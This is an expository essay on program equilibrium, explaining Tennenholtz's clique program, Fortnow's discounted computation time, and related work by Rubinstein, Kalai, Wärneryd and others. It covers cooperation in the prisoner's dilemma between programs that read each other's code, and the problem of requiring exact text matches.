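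In Oesterheld's later definition, a program can choose C or D based on the opponent's program in any way it can compute. Suppose the opponent might submit any of ten texts, one of which is identical to the program's own. Without randomising, a program in a full programming language could respond to these texts in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different ways. A program in Tennenholtz's grammar could respond in only four, because it has to treat the nine other texts alike.

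Tennenholtz says that his simplified language involves no loss of generality, since every programming language has similar constructs. This is fair for the equilibria he constructs, because a programmer could write the same programs in C or Java. But programs in his language can't behave in all the ways that programs in those languages can. The closest they can come to "I will cooperate if you will" is "I will cooperate if your text is the same as mine", which excludes any opponent that would cooperate but is written differently.

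### Halting, errors, precision and timing

The narrowness of the language makes the program game easy to define. There are no loops, so every program ends after a limited number of steps, and the regress of mutual simulation cannot start. A program is valid if every branch leads to a DO with a definite action. Anyone can check this by following the branches. The program

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0);
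ELSE;
STOP;
```

fails the check, because it selects no action when the texts differ. So does a program that applies DO to a variable before giving it a value.

For richer languages, Tennenholtz says it is straightforward to require that every program reach a DO regardless of the other players' programs. Enforcing this requirement is harder, because no general procedure can decide whether any given program in a full programming language will halt. Whether a program halts can also depend on which other programs are allowed. Duclaux and colleagues therefore apply the condition to the whole set of programs, which they call "mutually halting" if each program gives an action when run on any program in the set. They also assume that the set contains every constant program, so that players can always choose a plain action as in the base game.

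The condition has to apply to the whole set of programs. Suppose program A cooperates with its own copies, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its action. Let B be the same program with an extra space. A and B each halt against themselves and against constant programs. But when A plays B, their texts differ, so each runs the other and neither finishes. A rule-maker could therefore admit A or B along with the constant programs, but not both.

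If a player submits a faulty program, Tennenholtz gives that player a payoff far below anything in the base game and gives everyone who submitted a valid program a payoff far above anything in it. (The version on his website reverses the sign of the inequality for the offender, but the wording is clear.) No profile with a faulty program can be an equilibrium, because whoever submitted it would do better with any valid one. A player with a valid program also cannot gain by switching to a faulty one. The results are therefore the same as if the rules excluded faulty programs, and the rest of the paper assumes that all programs are valid.

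The grammar describes a mixed action as a tuple of real numbers, but a computer cannot store every real number exactly. With k binary digits, it can represent a probability to within 2⁻ᵏ. With ten digits, for example, the closest it can get to 1/3 is 341/1024, or about 0.3330. Tennenholtz says that his results can be adapted to this limit but omits the details. The clique program is unaffected because it uses only the probabilities 0 and 1.

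Finally, the players' actions take effect simultaneously, as in any one-shot game. Each program can read the other's instructions, which exist before either acts, but neither has access to the other's chosen action, and a random draw in one cannot affect the other.

Tennenholtz adds that the computer need not carry out the actions and may just compute them. But in the disk-space story, if the computer only reported "cooperate" to a programmer who still controlled the disk, the programmer would gain a point by ignoring the report. The model assumes that the selected actions are carried out, so something in the real setting has to ensure that they are. Unlike a contract with fines, this leaves the payoffs unchanged, but it still binds players to their programs' output.

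### Fortnow's discounted computation time

Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) lets each player submit any Turing machine, including one with loops. Each machine receives the text of both programs as input. To deal with programs that run for too long, Fortnow multiplies a player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps the player's program takes to choose its action and δ is slightly less than 1.

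Fortnow suggests thinking of δ as about 1 − 10⁻¹². A payoff of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma is then worth about 1.998 after a billion steps, but only about 0.74 after a trillion, which is less than an immediate payoff of 1. Comparing two short texts takes too few steps to reduce the payoff noticeably. He requires the payoffs of the base game to be non-negative, as they are here. If payoffs could be negative, discounting would shrink a player's losses and reward delay.

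A player whose program never produces a valid action gets zero. If the other player's program does produce one, that player gets the best payoff the action could have earned, discounted only for their own program's running time, so they are not hurt when their opponent's program gets stuck.

Under these rules, if two programs each simulate the other to copy its action, both run forever and both players get zero. If Row instead submitted a program that cooperates at once, Column's program would finish its simulation and cooperate too, and both players would get almost 2. Endless simulation is therefore not an equilibrium in Fortnow's game.

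Fortnow also reverses Tennenholtz's treatment of chance by making the programs deterministic and letting players choose among them at random. He leaves open whether Kleene's recursion theorem could remove the need to give each program its own text as an input. Nakayama had already used the theorem this way for the prisoner's dilemma.

Discounting also changes which strategies are in equilibrium in games that are hard to compute. Fortnow considers chess with payoffs of 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. Without discounting for time, perfect play is the only equilibrium. Fortnow assumes that perfect play requires searching the whole game tree, which would take so long that a player would get more by resigning on the first move. He expects, but does not prove, that equilibrium play would look more like that of actual players, who do a limited search and then estimate the position.

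The advantage of running an opponent's program is clearest in a game where each player names a whole number. The higher number wins 100, the lower gets nothing, and equal numbers earn 50 each. This game has no Nash equilibrium, because a player can always do better by naming a large enough number. Tennenholtz's language would not help, since a program has to give every unfamiliar text the same reply, and an opponent can choose a number that beats it. In Fortnow's equilibrium, both programs name 1 if they recognise each other, and each player gets almost 50. If a program receives an unexpected text, it runs that text until it produces a number, then names a number one higher. The deviating player gets zero, because their program either loses or never stops.

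These programs can do far more than any program in Tennenholtz's language, but they still begin by checking whether the opponent's text exactly matches what they expect. They run the opponent only if the text doesn't match, and only to punish it.

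## How the clique program sustains cooperation

Fortnow's programs reward an exact match and punish everything else, and Tennenholtz had already applied the same rule to the prisoner's dilemma. His Theorem 1 states that the game has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. Tennenholtz proves it by writing down one program for both players to submit:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0);
ELSE DO(0, 1);
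STOP;
```

Here, A means this exact text, not other wordings of the clique program. The theorem is only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. It doesn't cover whether there are other equilibria or which one the players would reach.

### The proof of Theorem 1

Checking that a pair of programs is an equilibrium means holding one player's program fixed and considering every program the other player could submit. Program A gives both players the same instructions, so it is enough to fix Column's program at A and vary Row's.

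If Row also submits A, both players cooperate and Row gets 2.

If Row submits any other text, Column's program defects. Row's program may be long or short, may randomise, and may test its index. All that matters for Row's payoff is the probability x with which it ends up cooperating. Row's expected payoff is

x·0 + (1 − x)·1 = 1 − x,

which is at most 1. Row has therefore lost at least a point by leaving A. The same reasoning applies to Column, so neither player can gain by switching, and the pair (A, A) is a program equilibrium.

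The proof covers infinitely many alternatives in one step because A responds to all of them in the same way. In Tennenholtz's notation, a deviator gets xb + (1 − x)d, which is at most d and therefore less than a. Duclaux and colleagues give the argument in a one-line footnote. They add the condition that the rules must allow the clique program. If the rules allowed only constant programs, the players would face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

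The proof does not use c, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. If c rose from 3 to 1,000, (A, A) would still be an equilibrium and a deviator would still get at most 1. In the indefinitely repeated game, by contrast, two players who use grim can sustain cooperation only if the probability of another round is at least (c − a)/(c − d), and the same change in c would raise this threshold from 1/2 to 998/999. The games differ because a defector in the repeated game gets c once before the punishment starts, while in the program game the punishment takes effect in the same move as the deviation.

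### Why no deviator can collect 3

Row gets 3 only if Row defects while Column cooperates. Column's program cooperates only if Row's program has the text A, so Row would have to submit A. But A cooperates when it faces A, so Row cannot get 3.

The dominance argument for defecting holds Column's action fixed. When Row compares programs, Column's program is fixed, but Column's action depends on which program Row submits. Row can change its own action only by changing its program, and Column's program detects that change.

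Even a very small change to the program ends cooperation. Suppose Row replaces DO(1, 0) in A with DO(0.99, 0.01), hoping to defect once in 100 times. In the base game, this would raise Row's expected payoff against a player who cooperates from 2 to 2.01. In the program game, the two texts now differ, so both programs go to their ELSE branches and both players defect. Row gets 1, and the altered instruction never runs. The constant program `DO(0.99, 0.01);` would earn Row even less, 0.01 on average, because Row would nearly always cooperate with a defector.

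Row could also write a program that makes player 1 defect and player 2 cooperate when both players submit it. Row would earn 3 if Column submitted the same text, but Column has submitted A and would have no reason to prefer a text that leaves Column with 0.

Barasz and colleagues call a program "unexploitable" if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Among programs that don't randomise, if an unexploitable program also cooperates with its own copy, then it is an equilibrium for both players to submit it. Its opponent can never get 3, and both players already get the next best payoff, 2, when they both submit it. Duclaux and colleagues use this argument for a later program that looks for proofs about its opponent instead of comparing texts. The clique program goes further than the argument requires, because it also prevents every opponent except its exact copy from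 getting 2.

### Four programs in one table

Let B be a variant of A with the two branches swapped:

```
IF P1 ≠ P2 THEN DO(0, 1);
ELSE DO(1, 0);
STOP;
```

B also cooperates with its own copies and defects against every other text. Adding the two constant programs gives each player four possible submissions. Each cell again lists Row's payoff first, then Column's.

| Row submits | Column: A | Column: B | Column: always defect | Column: always cooperate |
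|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Always defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If Column submits A, Row gets 2 from A, 1 from B, 1 from always defecting and 0 from always cooperating, so A is Row's only best reply. An equilibrium is strict if any player who switches ends up worse off. By the proof of Theorem 1, (A, A) is strict in the whole program game as well as in this table, and a player who switches loses at least a − d, which is one point here. Oesterheld states the same result for payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, for which a − d is two points.

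A strict equilibrium is rather odd in a game of programs, because a programmer can nearly always reword a program without changing what it does. If Column's program responded only to the behaviour of Row's program, the reworded version would earn Row the same payoff as the original, and the equilibrium could not be strict. (A, A) is strict because A responds to wording. Row loses a point by replacing A with B, although both follow the same rule.

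Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the same four payoffs and calls the program IsMeBot. He writes that an opponent of IsMeBot has an incentive to "be IsMeBot". His definition of program equilibrium is stricter than Tennenholtz's because it requires that a player who alone switches programs get a lower payoff, while Tennenholtz's requires only that the payoff not rise. The pair (A, A) satisfies both definitions.

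Mutual constant defection satisfies only Tennenholtz's condition, because Row can switch to A or B without loss. Duclaux and colleagues prove a similar general result. If each player submits the constant program for their action in an equilibrium of the base game where nobody randomises, those programs form a program equilibrium, because a player facing a constant program has the same choice as in the base game. Letting programs read each other therefore adds the cooperative equilibrium without removing mutual defection.

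The pair (A, B) is not an equilibrium. Both players defect and get 1, although each program would cooperate with its own copy. Either player could get 2 by switching to the other's program, but if both switch, the texts still differ and both players still get 1.

The pair in which Row submits A and Column always defects is not an equilibrium either. Row cannot do better, but Column could raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by copying Row's text. No pair that includes constant cooperation is an equilibrium. A constant cooperator who faces one of the other three programs gets 0 and could get at least 1 by defecting, and if both players always cooperate, either could get 3 by defecting. The three equilibria in the table are therefore (A, A), (B, B) and mutual constant defection. The full program game has infinitely many equilibria, because each wording of the clique program gives a separate cooperative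 one.

There are still more equilibria if players can choose their programs at random, as Duclaux and colleagues allow. If each player tosses a coin to choose between A and B, the texts match half the time and each player gets 1.5 on average. Neither can do better, since A and B both earn 1.5 against such an opponent and any other text earns at most 1. With k equally likely wordings, the average is 1 + 1/k, or 1.1 for ten wordings.

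### Comparing the clique program with constant defection

Mutual constant defection may be an equilibrium, but in Tennenholtz's language a player has a good reason not to submit a constant defector, because program A weakly dominates it. A never does worse than constant defection, whatever the opponent submits, and does better against at least one opponent. Tennenholtz does not claim this, but it follows from his grammar.

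In that grammar, a two-player program has one reply to an exact copy of itself and one to every other text. For any text Column submits, we can compare what Row gets from A with what Row gets from `DO(0, 1);`.

| Column's text | Row's payoff from A | Row's payoff from `DO(0, 1);` |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| `DO(0, 1);` | 1 | 1 |
| Any other text, which cooperates with unfamiliar texts with probability y | 1 + 2y | 1 + 2y |

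The last line depends on the grammar. If Column's program is neither A nor `DO(0, 1);`, it cannot distinguish between the two, so it must respond to both in the same way. Row defects whichever of the two it submits, so its payoffs are equal. A does better than `DO(0, 1);` when Column submits A, and the two tie against every other program.

The same comparison works for other wordings of constant defection, as long as the text defects for whichever player submits it. It fails for a text that always defects for player 1 but cooperates with its own copy for player 2. If Column submitted that text, Row would get 3 by submitting it too, but only 1 by submitting A.

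A also beats the other simple programs. Against every possible text, it earns at least one point more than either constant cooperation or the irrational program that defects against its own copies and cooperates with all other texts. Once a player discards the programs that A dominates, the only remaining programs that neither randomise nor test their index are clique programs.

If both players restrict themselves to clique programs, they no longer face a dilemma. They get 2 each if their texts match and 1 each if they don't, so their interests coincide completely. Neither can exploit the other's cooperation, and the only remaining risk is that they write different texts.

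The players cannot use weak dominance to choose between A and B. If Row assigns probability r to Column submitting A, then A is worth r points more than constant defection, so even a small chance of meeting A makes it the better choice. By the same argument, B also weakly dominates constant defection, and it is worth more than A if Column is more likely to submit B than A. Neither program dominates the other, because each is the only best reply to itself.

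The result also depends on the language's limits. In a full programming language, Column could submit a program that defects against the text A and cooperates with every other text. If Row submits A, both players defect and Row gets 1. If Row submits constant defection, `DO(0, 1);`, Column's program cooperates and Row gets 3. A therefore no longer weakly dominates constant defection. Tennenholtz's grammar rules out Column's program because no program can contain another program's text for comparison.

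Barasz and colleagues use an opponent of this kind to show that no program is best against all opponents. For any program, some opponent cooperates with every program except that one. More generally, an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code, however arbitrary.

How much this matters to Row depends on how likely such an opponent is. Let r be the probability that Column submits A, and s the probability that Column submits the program that singles out A for defection. Suppose any other program Column might submit treats A and constant defection alike. In the first two cases, A contributes 2r + s to Row's expected payoff and constant defection contributes r + 3s, so A is better if r is more than twice s. A self-interested player has little apparent reason to submit a program that gives every constant defector a payoff of 3. One of Barasz and colleagues' own counterexamples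 is a program that cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate with a constant defector, and they likewise would not expect it to arise naturally.

(A, A) remains a strict equilibrium however sophisticated the other programs are, because the proof of Theorem 1 uses only how A treats programs whose text differs from its own. Weak dominance is less robust because it requires a restriction on how all other programs treat A.

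### Which outcomes can occur in equilibrium

Suppose the programs use only pure actions, so each plays either C or D for certain. As in Rubinstein's machine game, no equilibrium can have one player cooperating and the other defecting, because the cooperator would do better by submitting a constant defector. Mutual cooperation is the equilibrium outcome of (A, A), and mutual defection is the equilibrium outcome of two constant defectors. These are therefore the only equilibrium outcomes with pure actions in Tennenholtz's language, or in any other that includes constant defection and a clique program.

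His grammar also determines which pairs of programs can produce these outcomes, although he does not work this out in his paper. Suppose the players submit different texts, and Row's program cooperates with probability x and Column's with probability y. Row's expected payoff is 1 + 2y − x. Row could instead submit a constant defector, worded so that it doesn't match Column's text. Column's program would treat it like any other unfamiliar text and still cooperate with probability y, so Row would get 1 + 2y. Row gains by switching unless x is 0, so x must be 0 in equilibrium, and by the same argument y must be 0 too.

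So in this language, two players with different texts always defect in equilibrium. Richer languages allow different programs to cooperate in equilibrium. In Howard's symbiotic pair, for example, each program cooperates with the other's text and defects against everything else.

If both players submit the same text and cooperate, that text must also deter deviation. With pure actions, it has to defect against every other text, because otherwise a player could switch to a constant defector and get 3. For programs that neither randomise nor test their index, the only equilibria are therefore two copies of the same clique program, or any two constant defectors, whether or not their texts match. Programs that test their index add more equilibrium pairs but no new outcomes.

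If programs can randomise, the punishment can be milder than A's. Suppose a program always cooperates with its copies and cooperates with other texts with probability y. A deviator who always defects gets 1 + 2y, which is no more than the 2 from mutual cooperation as long as y is at most one half. Players who expect accidental mismatches have a reason to choose a milder punishment. If two differently worded programs of this kind each have y = 0.4, they get 1.4 each when they meet, compared with 1 each for A and B, while a deliberate defector gets only 1.8.

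With milder punishment, however, the size of the temptation payoff c matters again, because the largest safe value of y is (a − d)/(c − d). If c were 1,000, the program could cooperate with unfamiliar texts at most once in 999 games. The size of c does not affect whether A sustains cooperation, because A never cooperates with a deviator.

Randomising also lets the players share the gains from cooperation unequally. A single text can test MY INDEX and, when it meets its own copy, make Row cooperate with probability p and Column with probability q. If the text defects against all others, a deviator gets at most 1, while Row gets 1 + 2q − p from staying with it and Column gets 1 + 2p − q. Both payoffs are at least 1 if neither probability is more than twice the other, so every such pair gives an equilibrium.

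For example, Row can always cooperate while Column cooperates three-quarters of the time, for payoffs of 1.5 and 2.25. At the limit, Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time. Column then gets 2.5, more than from full mutual cooperation, and Row gets 1, the same as from mutual defection. Row has nothing to gain by switching programs, so text comparison can sustain even this unequal arrangement as an equilibrium.

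### Theorem 2

Theorem 2 extends this method to every finite game, with any number of players. It uses each player's threat point, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player if they choose their mixed actions independently and the player makes the best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, the threat point is 1. A set of payoffs, one for each player, can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when some combination of independent mixed actions produces it and it gives every player at least their threat point. All the players submit the same text, which lists an agreed action for each of them and, for each possible deviator, the actions by which the others hold that player to their threat point. Each copy compares its text with the others'. If they all match, it plays the agreed action, and if one player's text differs, it plays its part in punishing that player.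 A lone deviator therefore gets no more than their threat point and cannot gain. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, later obtained all feasible payoffs that meet the same minimum in two-player games, using a general model of conditional commitments instead of programs. Tennenholtz's payoffs have to be feasible "without correlation", as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* puts it, because the programs make their random choices separately. With c = 5 instead of 3, two players who tossed a shared coin to decide which of them defects would get 2.5 each on average, and no pair of independent mixed actions gives both players that much.

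## What the 2004 result changed in game theory

Theorem 1 does not refute the dominance argument for defecting. In the base game, whatever probability of cooperation Row expects from Column, Row scores one point more by playing D than by playing C. Tennenholtz dropped the assumption that this probability stays the same when Row changes its choice.

### The assumption that Column's action stays fixed

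Suppose Row submits a program p. Let x(p) be the probability with which Row then cooperates, and y(p) the probability with which Column's program cooperates after reading p. Row's expected payoff is

1 + 2y(p) − x(p).

In the base game y is a constant, so Row can raise its payoff only by lowering x. In the program game both x and y depend on p. If Column has submitted the clique program A and Row replaces A with a constant defector, x and y both fall from 1 to 0. Row gains one point from the fall in x but loses two from the fall in y.

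The players still choose their programs independently, and to test for equilibrium we hold Column's program fixed while varying Row's. Defection dominates in the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual cooperation is an ordinary Nash equilibrium outcome in the separate game of choosing programs, so the two results don't conflict.

Rapoport had also argued that Column's choice would vary with Row's, but he assumed that two rational players would reach the same answer. In the program game, the choices are connected because Column's program reads the text of Row's program. A theorist who rejects Rapoport's reasoning can accept this connection, since the text exists before either player acts.

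This still requires each player to know the opponent's algorithm, which Rubinstein calls a very strong assumption. In an ordinary equilibrium, players know how the others behave, probably because they have observed a settled pattern of play. A complete algorithm also shows how the opponent would respond to programs that nobody has submitted. The clique program's threat to defect is one such response.

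### Why strategies that respond to strategies were hard to define

The philosopher David Gauthier had proposed a disposition for people that is close to the clique program. His "constrained maximiser" cooperates with other constrained maximisers and defects against "straightforward maximisers", who always defect. If everyone's disposition is public, two constrained maximisers get 2 each and players in any other pairing get 1 each, so mutual constrained maximisation is an equilibrium.

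Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, objects that Gauthier leaves out some dispositions. Two dispositions and two actions allow four rules, and Gauthier omits two of them, cooperating with both types and cooperating only with straightforward maximisers. Once these are available, the constrained maximiser needs instructions for meeting them, which creates further rules, and so on.

Rubinstein's count of rules already implied that starting with a larger set would not help. An argument from Georg Cantor shows how to find a missing rule. Suppose a set S contained every possible rule for responding to the members of S with C or D. Define a new rule t that responds to each rule s in S by doing the opposite of what s does against itself. For example, if S contained only the clique program, constant defection and constant cooperation, t would cooperate with constant defection and defect against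 the other two. Whatever S contains, t differs from every rule s in S in its response to s, so t is not in S. This contradicts the assumption that S contained every rule. The argument works whenever there are at least two actions. Wärneryd concludes that no game can both make strategies perfectly observable and allow every logically possible strategy.

A programming language avoids the contradiction by leaving some rules out. It defines which texts are programs, and each program responds to every other, but some patterns of responses may have no program. Nobody can write t in Tennenholtz's grammar, because a program cannot determine how another program plays against a copy of itself.

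In a full programming language, a programmer can write t as a program that runs the opponent's program on that program's own text and does the opposite. This t halts against any program that halts when it meets its own copy. But when t meets its own copy, it has to do the opposite of whatever it does, so it never halts. The requirement that every program halt therefore excludes t.

Wärneryd solves the problem differently, by keeping all the rules but limiting what players observe. He sorts strategies into classes, and a player sees only the class of the opponent's strategy. With two classes there are four strategies, each written as a pair of actions. CD, for example, cooperates against the first class and defects against the second. If CD is alone in the first class, it behaves like a clique program, and two players who choose it are in equilibrium and get a payoff of 2 each.

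In Wärneryd's second example, the first class contains CC and CD, and the second contains DC and DD. Two players who choose CD are still in equilibrium, because switching to CC leaves a player's payoff at 2 and switching to DC or DD reduces it to 1. Neither player can tell whether the opponent has chosen exactly the same strategy, so Wärneryd infers that cooperation requires only information about what the opponent plans to do against a cooperator, not recognition of identical copies.

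### Repetition and memory limits

Tennenholtz describes programs as a way to apply the ideas behind folk theorems to one-shot games. In the program game, each program can respond to its opponent's text, as players in a repeated game respond to past moves, so no future rounds are needed.

The program game also removes doubt about whether a player will carry out a threat. After a defection in a repeated game, the victim must decide whether to punish, which may hurt both players. Game theorists therefore often require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' plans remain best replies to each other at every point the game could reach. A player who has submitted a program has no later decision to make. In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing doesn't hurt the punisher, since D is dominant. In the general games of Theorem 2 it can, but the programs still carry out the punishment.

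Repetition can do better than Tennenholtz's programs in some games, though. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), describe two players who each decide whether to enter a market:

| | Column enters | Column stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Row enters** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Row stays out** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

In a repeated game, the players can take turns entering alone and average 5 each. In a single game, two programs that randomise separately cannot coordinate which of them enters, so their best equal payoff in a program equilibrium is 2⁷⁄₉, which they get if each enters with probability 5/9.

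Tennenholtz also compares his result with work on memory limits, which he credits as the first to connect game theory closely with computer science. Neyman's result covers even players who could count to the last round, and Rubinstein's chapter *Finite Horizon Paradoxes* explains how. The players begin with a short series of moves that serve as coded messages, and each must repeat the other's message correctly, or both defect from then on. A machine needs states to handle the many messages it might receive, which leaves too few for counting.

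Rubinstein finds this ingenious but doubts that it explains cooperation. In a related game where either player can stop at any round, the standard theory predicts that players will stop at once. He expects that people would not, even with all the time and talent needed to analyse the game.

Cooperation in the program game does not depend on any such limit. In the proof of Theorem 1, Row can submit a program of any length, but gains nothing by using a more complex program against A. The programs must be finite and halt, but only so that the game is well defined.

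In the 1970s, Roy Radner suggested another approach, which relaxes the definition of equilibrium so that players ignore gains no larger than some amount ε. With the payoffs used here, mutual cooperation in the base game is then an equilibrium if ε is at least 1, because a defector gains only one point. In Tennenholtz's model, players take any gain, however small.

### Mediators, contracts and delegation

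Tennenholtz accepts that the computer in his model could be seen as a mediator, but says the model differs because the players interact through programs that reason about one another. As Kalai and colleagues explain, a player who has received a mediator's private message cannot affect how the others will act. In the entry game, entering is better whatever the other player does, so no mediator's advice can stop both from entering and getting 1 each. In Tennenholtz's model, however, a player can change the opponent's action by changing programs.

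Unlike contracts, clique programs don't need anyone to collect fines. Each program contains the condition for cooperating, and the punishment is D, an action already available in the base game. However, something must still carry out the programs' output.

Kalai and colleagues also point out that the parties to a contract must agree on one document, whereas players who make separate commitments can manage with less communication. This advantage is slight for clique programs, because the players must submit the same text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their own construction also needs substantial coordination.

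Some game theorists place program equilibrium in the theory of commitment that Thomas Schelling began in the 1950s. A player can commit by sending an agent with an irreversible instruction. An unconditional commitment doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. If Row is bound to cooperate, Column defects and Row gets 0. The commitment has to be conditional, like a shop's promise to match any competitor's price. On their view, a player who submits a program delegates the choice of action to it, and the program's instructions are a conditional commitment.

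Conditional commitments can easily contradict each other. Suppose two shops advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment and never on the final action. Each shop could advertise a posted price and a rule for responding to its competitor's posted price. If both shops post $500 and undercut the other's posted price by $50, both charge $450.

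They call such commitments "devices", and a device need not be a computer program. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough lawyer or act alone. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, while a tough lawyer is always aggressive. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice and is sometimes better. The lawyers recognise each other's type, so nobody has to compare texts.

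For Kalai and colleagues, a commitment is voluntary only if players can also choose not to commit. A player who doesn't commit chooses an action directly, and the opponent's device cannot respond to which action they choose. In Tennenholtz's model, every player submits a program, and others can read it even if it always plays the same action.

Kalai and colleagues also obtain the payoff of 5 each in the entry game. Each player submits probabilities for the four outcomes, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the players' probabilities match, the model adds the two random numbers, drops any whole part and uses the result to select an outcome. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The players might agree that Row enters alone if the result is below 0.5 and Column enters alone otherwise. Neither can bias the result by choosing a particular number, because the other's number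 is random. If the probabilities differ, each player takes their own fallback action, which serves as punishment.

A commitment must normally be visible as well as binding. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1985 argument by Katz and Shapiro that unobserved delegation cannot really change the equilibrium of a game. Later work found exceptions under a stricter definition of equilibrium. If Column's program could not read the text of Row's program, its action could not depend on what Row submitted.

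### The objection that this is a different game

Some critics, including Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, deny that there is a problem here to solve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of a true prisoner's dilemma, so the problem of achieving it is unsolvable. On this view, any argument that produces cooperation must be about a different game.

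This is correct, and it applies equally to repetition and contracts. The remaining question is which real situations the new game describes. According to the encyclopedia, conditional strategies are more convincing for someone designing agents to play the prisoner's dilemma than for someone playing it directly. The designer's strategy is an algorithm that defines the agent, while the direct player's is an intention that the player might abandon. The designer of a bidding program chooses a program, and so faces the program game, provided the programs can read each other and something carries out their decisions.

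Wärneryd doubts that the same reasoning applies to people. The economist Robert Frank has argued that evolution favoured physical traits, such as involuntary facial expressions, that reliably reveal a person's disposition. Wärneryd replies that evolution would favour defectors who displayed the same signs, and that people who reported their own strategies would have a reason to lie.

Some changes to the rules do not produce cooperation. Hume's second farmer can base his choice on what the first farmer did, and both still defect. Theorem 1 shows that letting players base their choices on each other's programs can produce cooperation even when letting them respond to actions does not.

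The encyclopedia suggests that the stag hunt might be a better model of cooperation that is difficult but possible. In its version, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. There are two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, but hunting stag is risky. If players in the program game can choose only between A and constant defection, that game also has two equilibria, one of them better for both players. Submitting A carries no such risk, because A defects against a constant defector, so this restricted game is easier than a stag hunt.

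### Binmore's objection

Binmore raised a separate difficulty in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he argues that when opponents reason differently, a rational player must be able to cope with them and exploit their mistakes. Otherwise, the player is like a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that he played correctly and would have won if his opponents had too. The clique program might seem open to this complaint, since it cooperates only with its own copy.

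However, it does better than the bridge expert. It gets 3 against a constant cooperator and 1 against a constant defector, the highest payoff available in each case. In Tennenholtz's language, where a program treats all unfamiliar texts alike, only an exact copy of another text could earn Row more against that text than A does.

Binmore's point still applies to those missed matches, and in a richer language A can miss other opportunities too.

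It may be impossible for any program to meet Binmore's standard in full. Rubinstein constructs a game in which Row's best reply is action a if Column plays a, and action c if Column plays b. Row's third action is never the best reply, and Row plays it by default if its program doesn't halt. Column's program can run Row's program to learn Row's action, then play b if Row plays a, and a if Row plays c. In both cases, Row fails to make the best reply. So no program for Row can make the best reply to every opponent, although Column may get a lower payoff by preventing Row from doing so.

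In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that always defects makes the best reply to any action the opponent takes, so defection is rational by Binmore's standard if rationality applies to actions. If it applies to the choice of program, the rational choice depends on which programs the opponent is likely to submit.

### What was new in 2004

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, say that Howard introduced the concept of program equilibrium and Tennenholtz formalised it further. Barasz and colleagues say Tennenholtz reproduced the earlier result. Both descriptions are fair for the clique program, which was already twenty years old in 2004 if we count McAfee's unpublished paper. But Howard argued that a population of such programs was stable, and he did not define an equilibrium between players who choose programs.

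Rubinstein had defined such a game in 1998, so the general model for two players was not new either.

| | Players choose programs | Number of players | Outcomes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard, 1988 | No, a tournament with a fixed population | Many, meeting in pairs | Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Rubinstein, 1998 | Yes | Two | Enforceable outcomes in pure actions, with the proof left to the reader |
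| Tennenholtz, 2004 | Yes | Any finite number | Every payoff that independent mixed actions can produce and that gives each player at least the threat point, with a proof |

Tennenholtz added the name and general definition of program equilibrium, the grammar that specifies the players' strategies, and the extension to mixed actions and any number of players. Theorem 2 also identifies all the equilibrium payoffs, while Rubinstein claimed only that enforceable outcomes are among the equilibria.

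Tennenholtz acknowledges earlier work on conditional moves by "Howard and Danielson", but he refers readers only to an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for an overview. A later version of the entry discusses both Nigel Howard and J. V. Howard. Tennenholtz probably meant Nigel, whose hierarchy of rules is the entry's main example of conditional moves.

Other theorists took up the concept quickly. Kalai and colleagues presented the first version of *Meta-Games and Program Equilibrium* at two conferences in 2004. Agreements under Theorem 2 withstand a single deviator, and Monderer and Tennenholtz later looked for equilibria that would also withstand coalitions of defectors. Barasz and colleagues list this research among the results that followed from the 2004 model, along with Fortnow's work and Peters and Szentes's extension to Bayesian games, in which players have private information.

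## The exact-match requirement and the attempts to relax it

Suppose two programmers have read Tennenholtz's proof and want to cooperate, and each writes a clique program without consulting the other. Unless the two texts match character for character, both programs defect and both players get 1.

A few added spaces, which Howard mentioned in 1988, are enough to make a clique program defect against an otherwise identical one. Critch gives the example of an added comment, a note to human readers that the computer skips, and points out that a clique program in C++ will also defect against one in Python. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques", even though each program would cooperate with its own copies.

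### What a mismatch costs

Two players who each choose uniformly at random among the same n wordings of the clique program are in equilibrium, but each player's expected payoff is only 1 + 1/n. With a hundred wordings that is 1.01, so the players lose 99% of the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

The equilibrium is also fragile. If Column picks one of ten wordings with probability 0.11 instead of 0.1, Row's best reply is to submit that wording every time, for an average payoff of 1.11.

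A well-known version of the program could therefore solve the problem of matching texts. If a fraction f of opponents copy a published text and the rest all write their own, copying earns 1 + f on average and a private wording earns 1, so nobody loses by copying. But the players have to find the same file and submit it unchanged.

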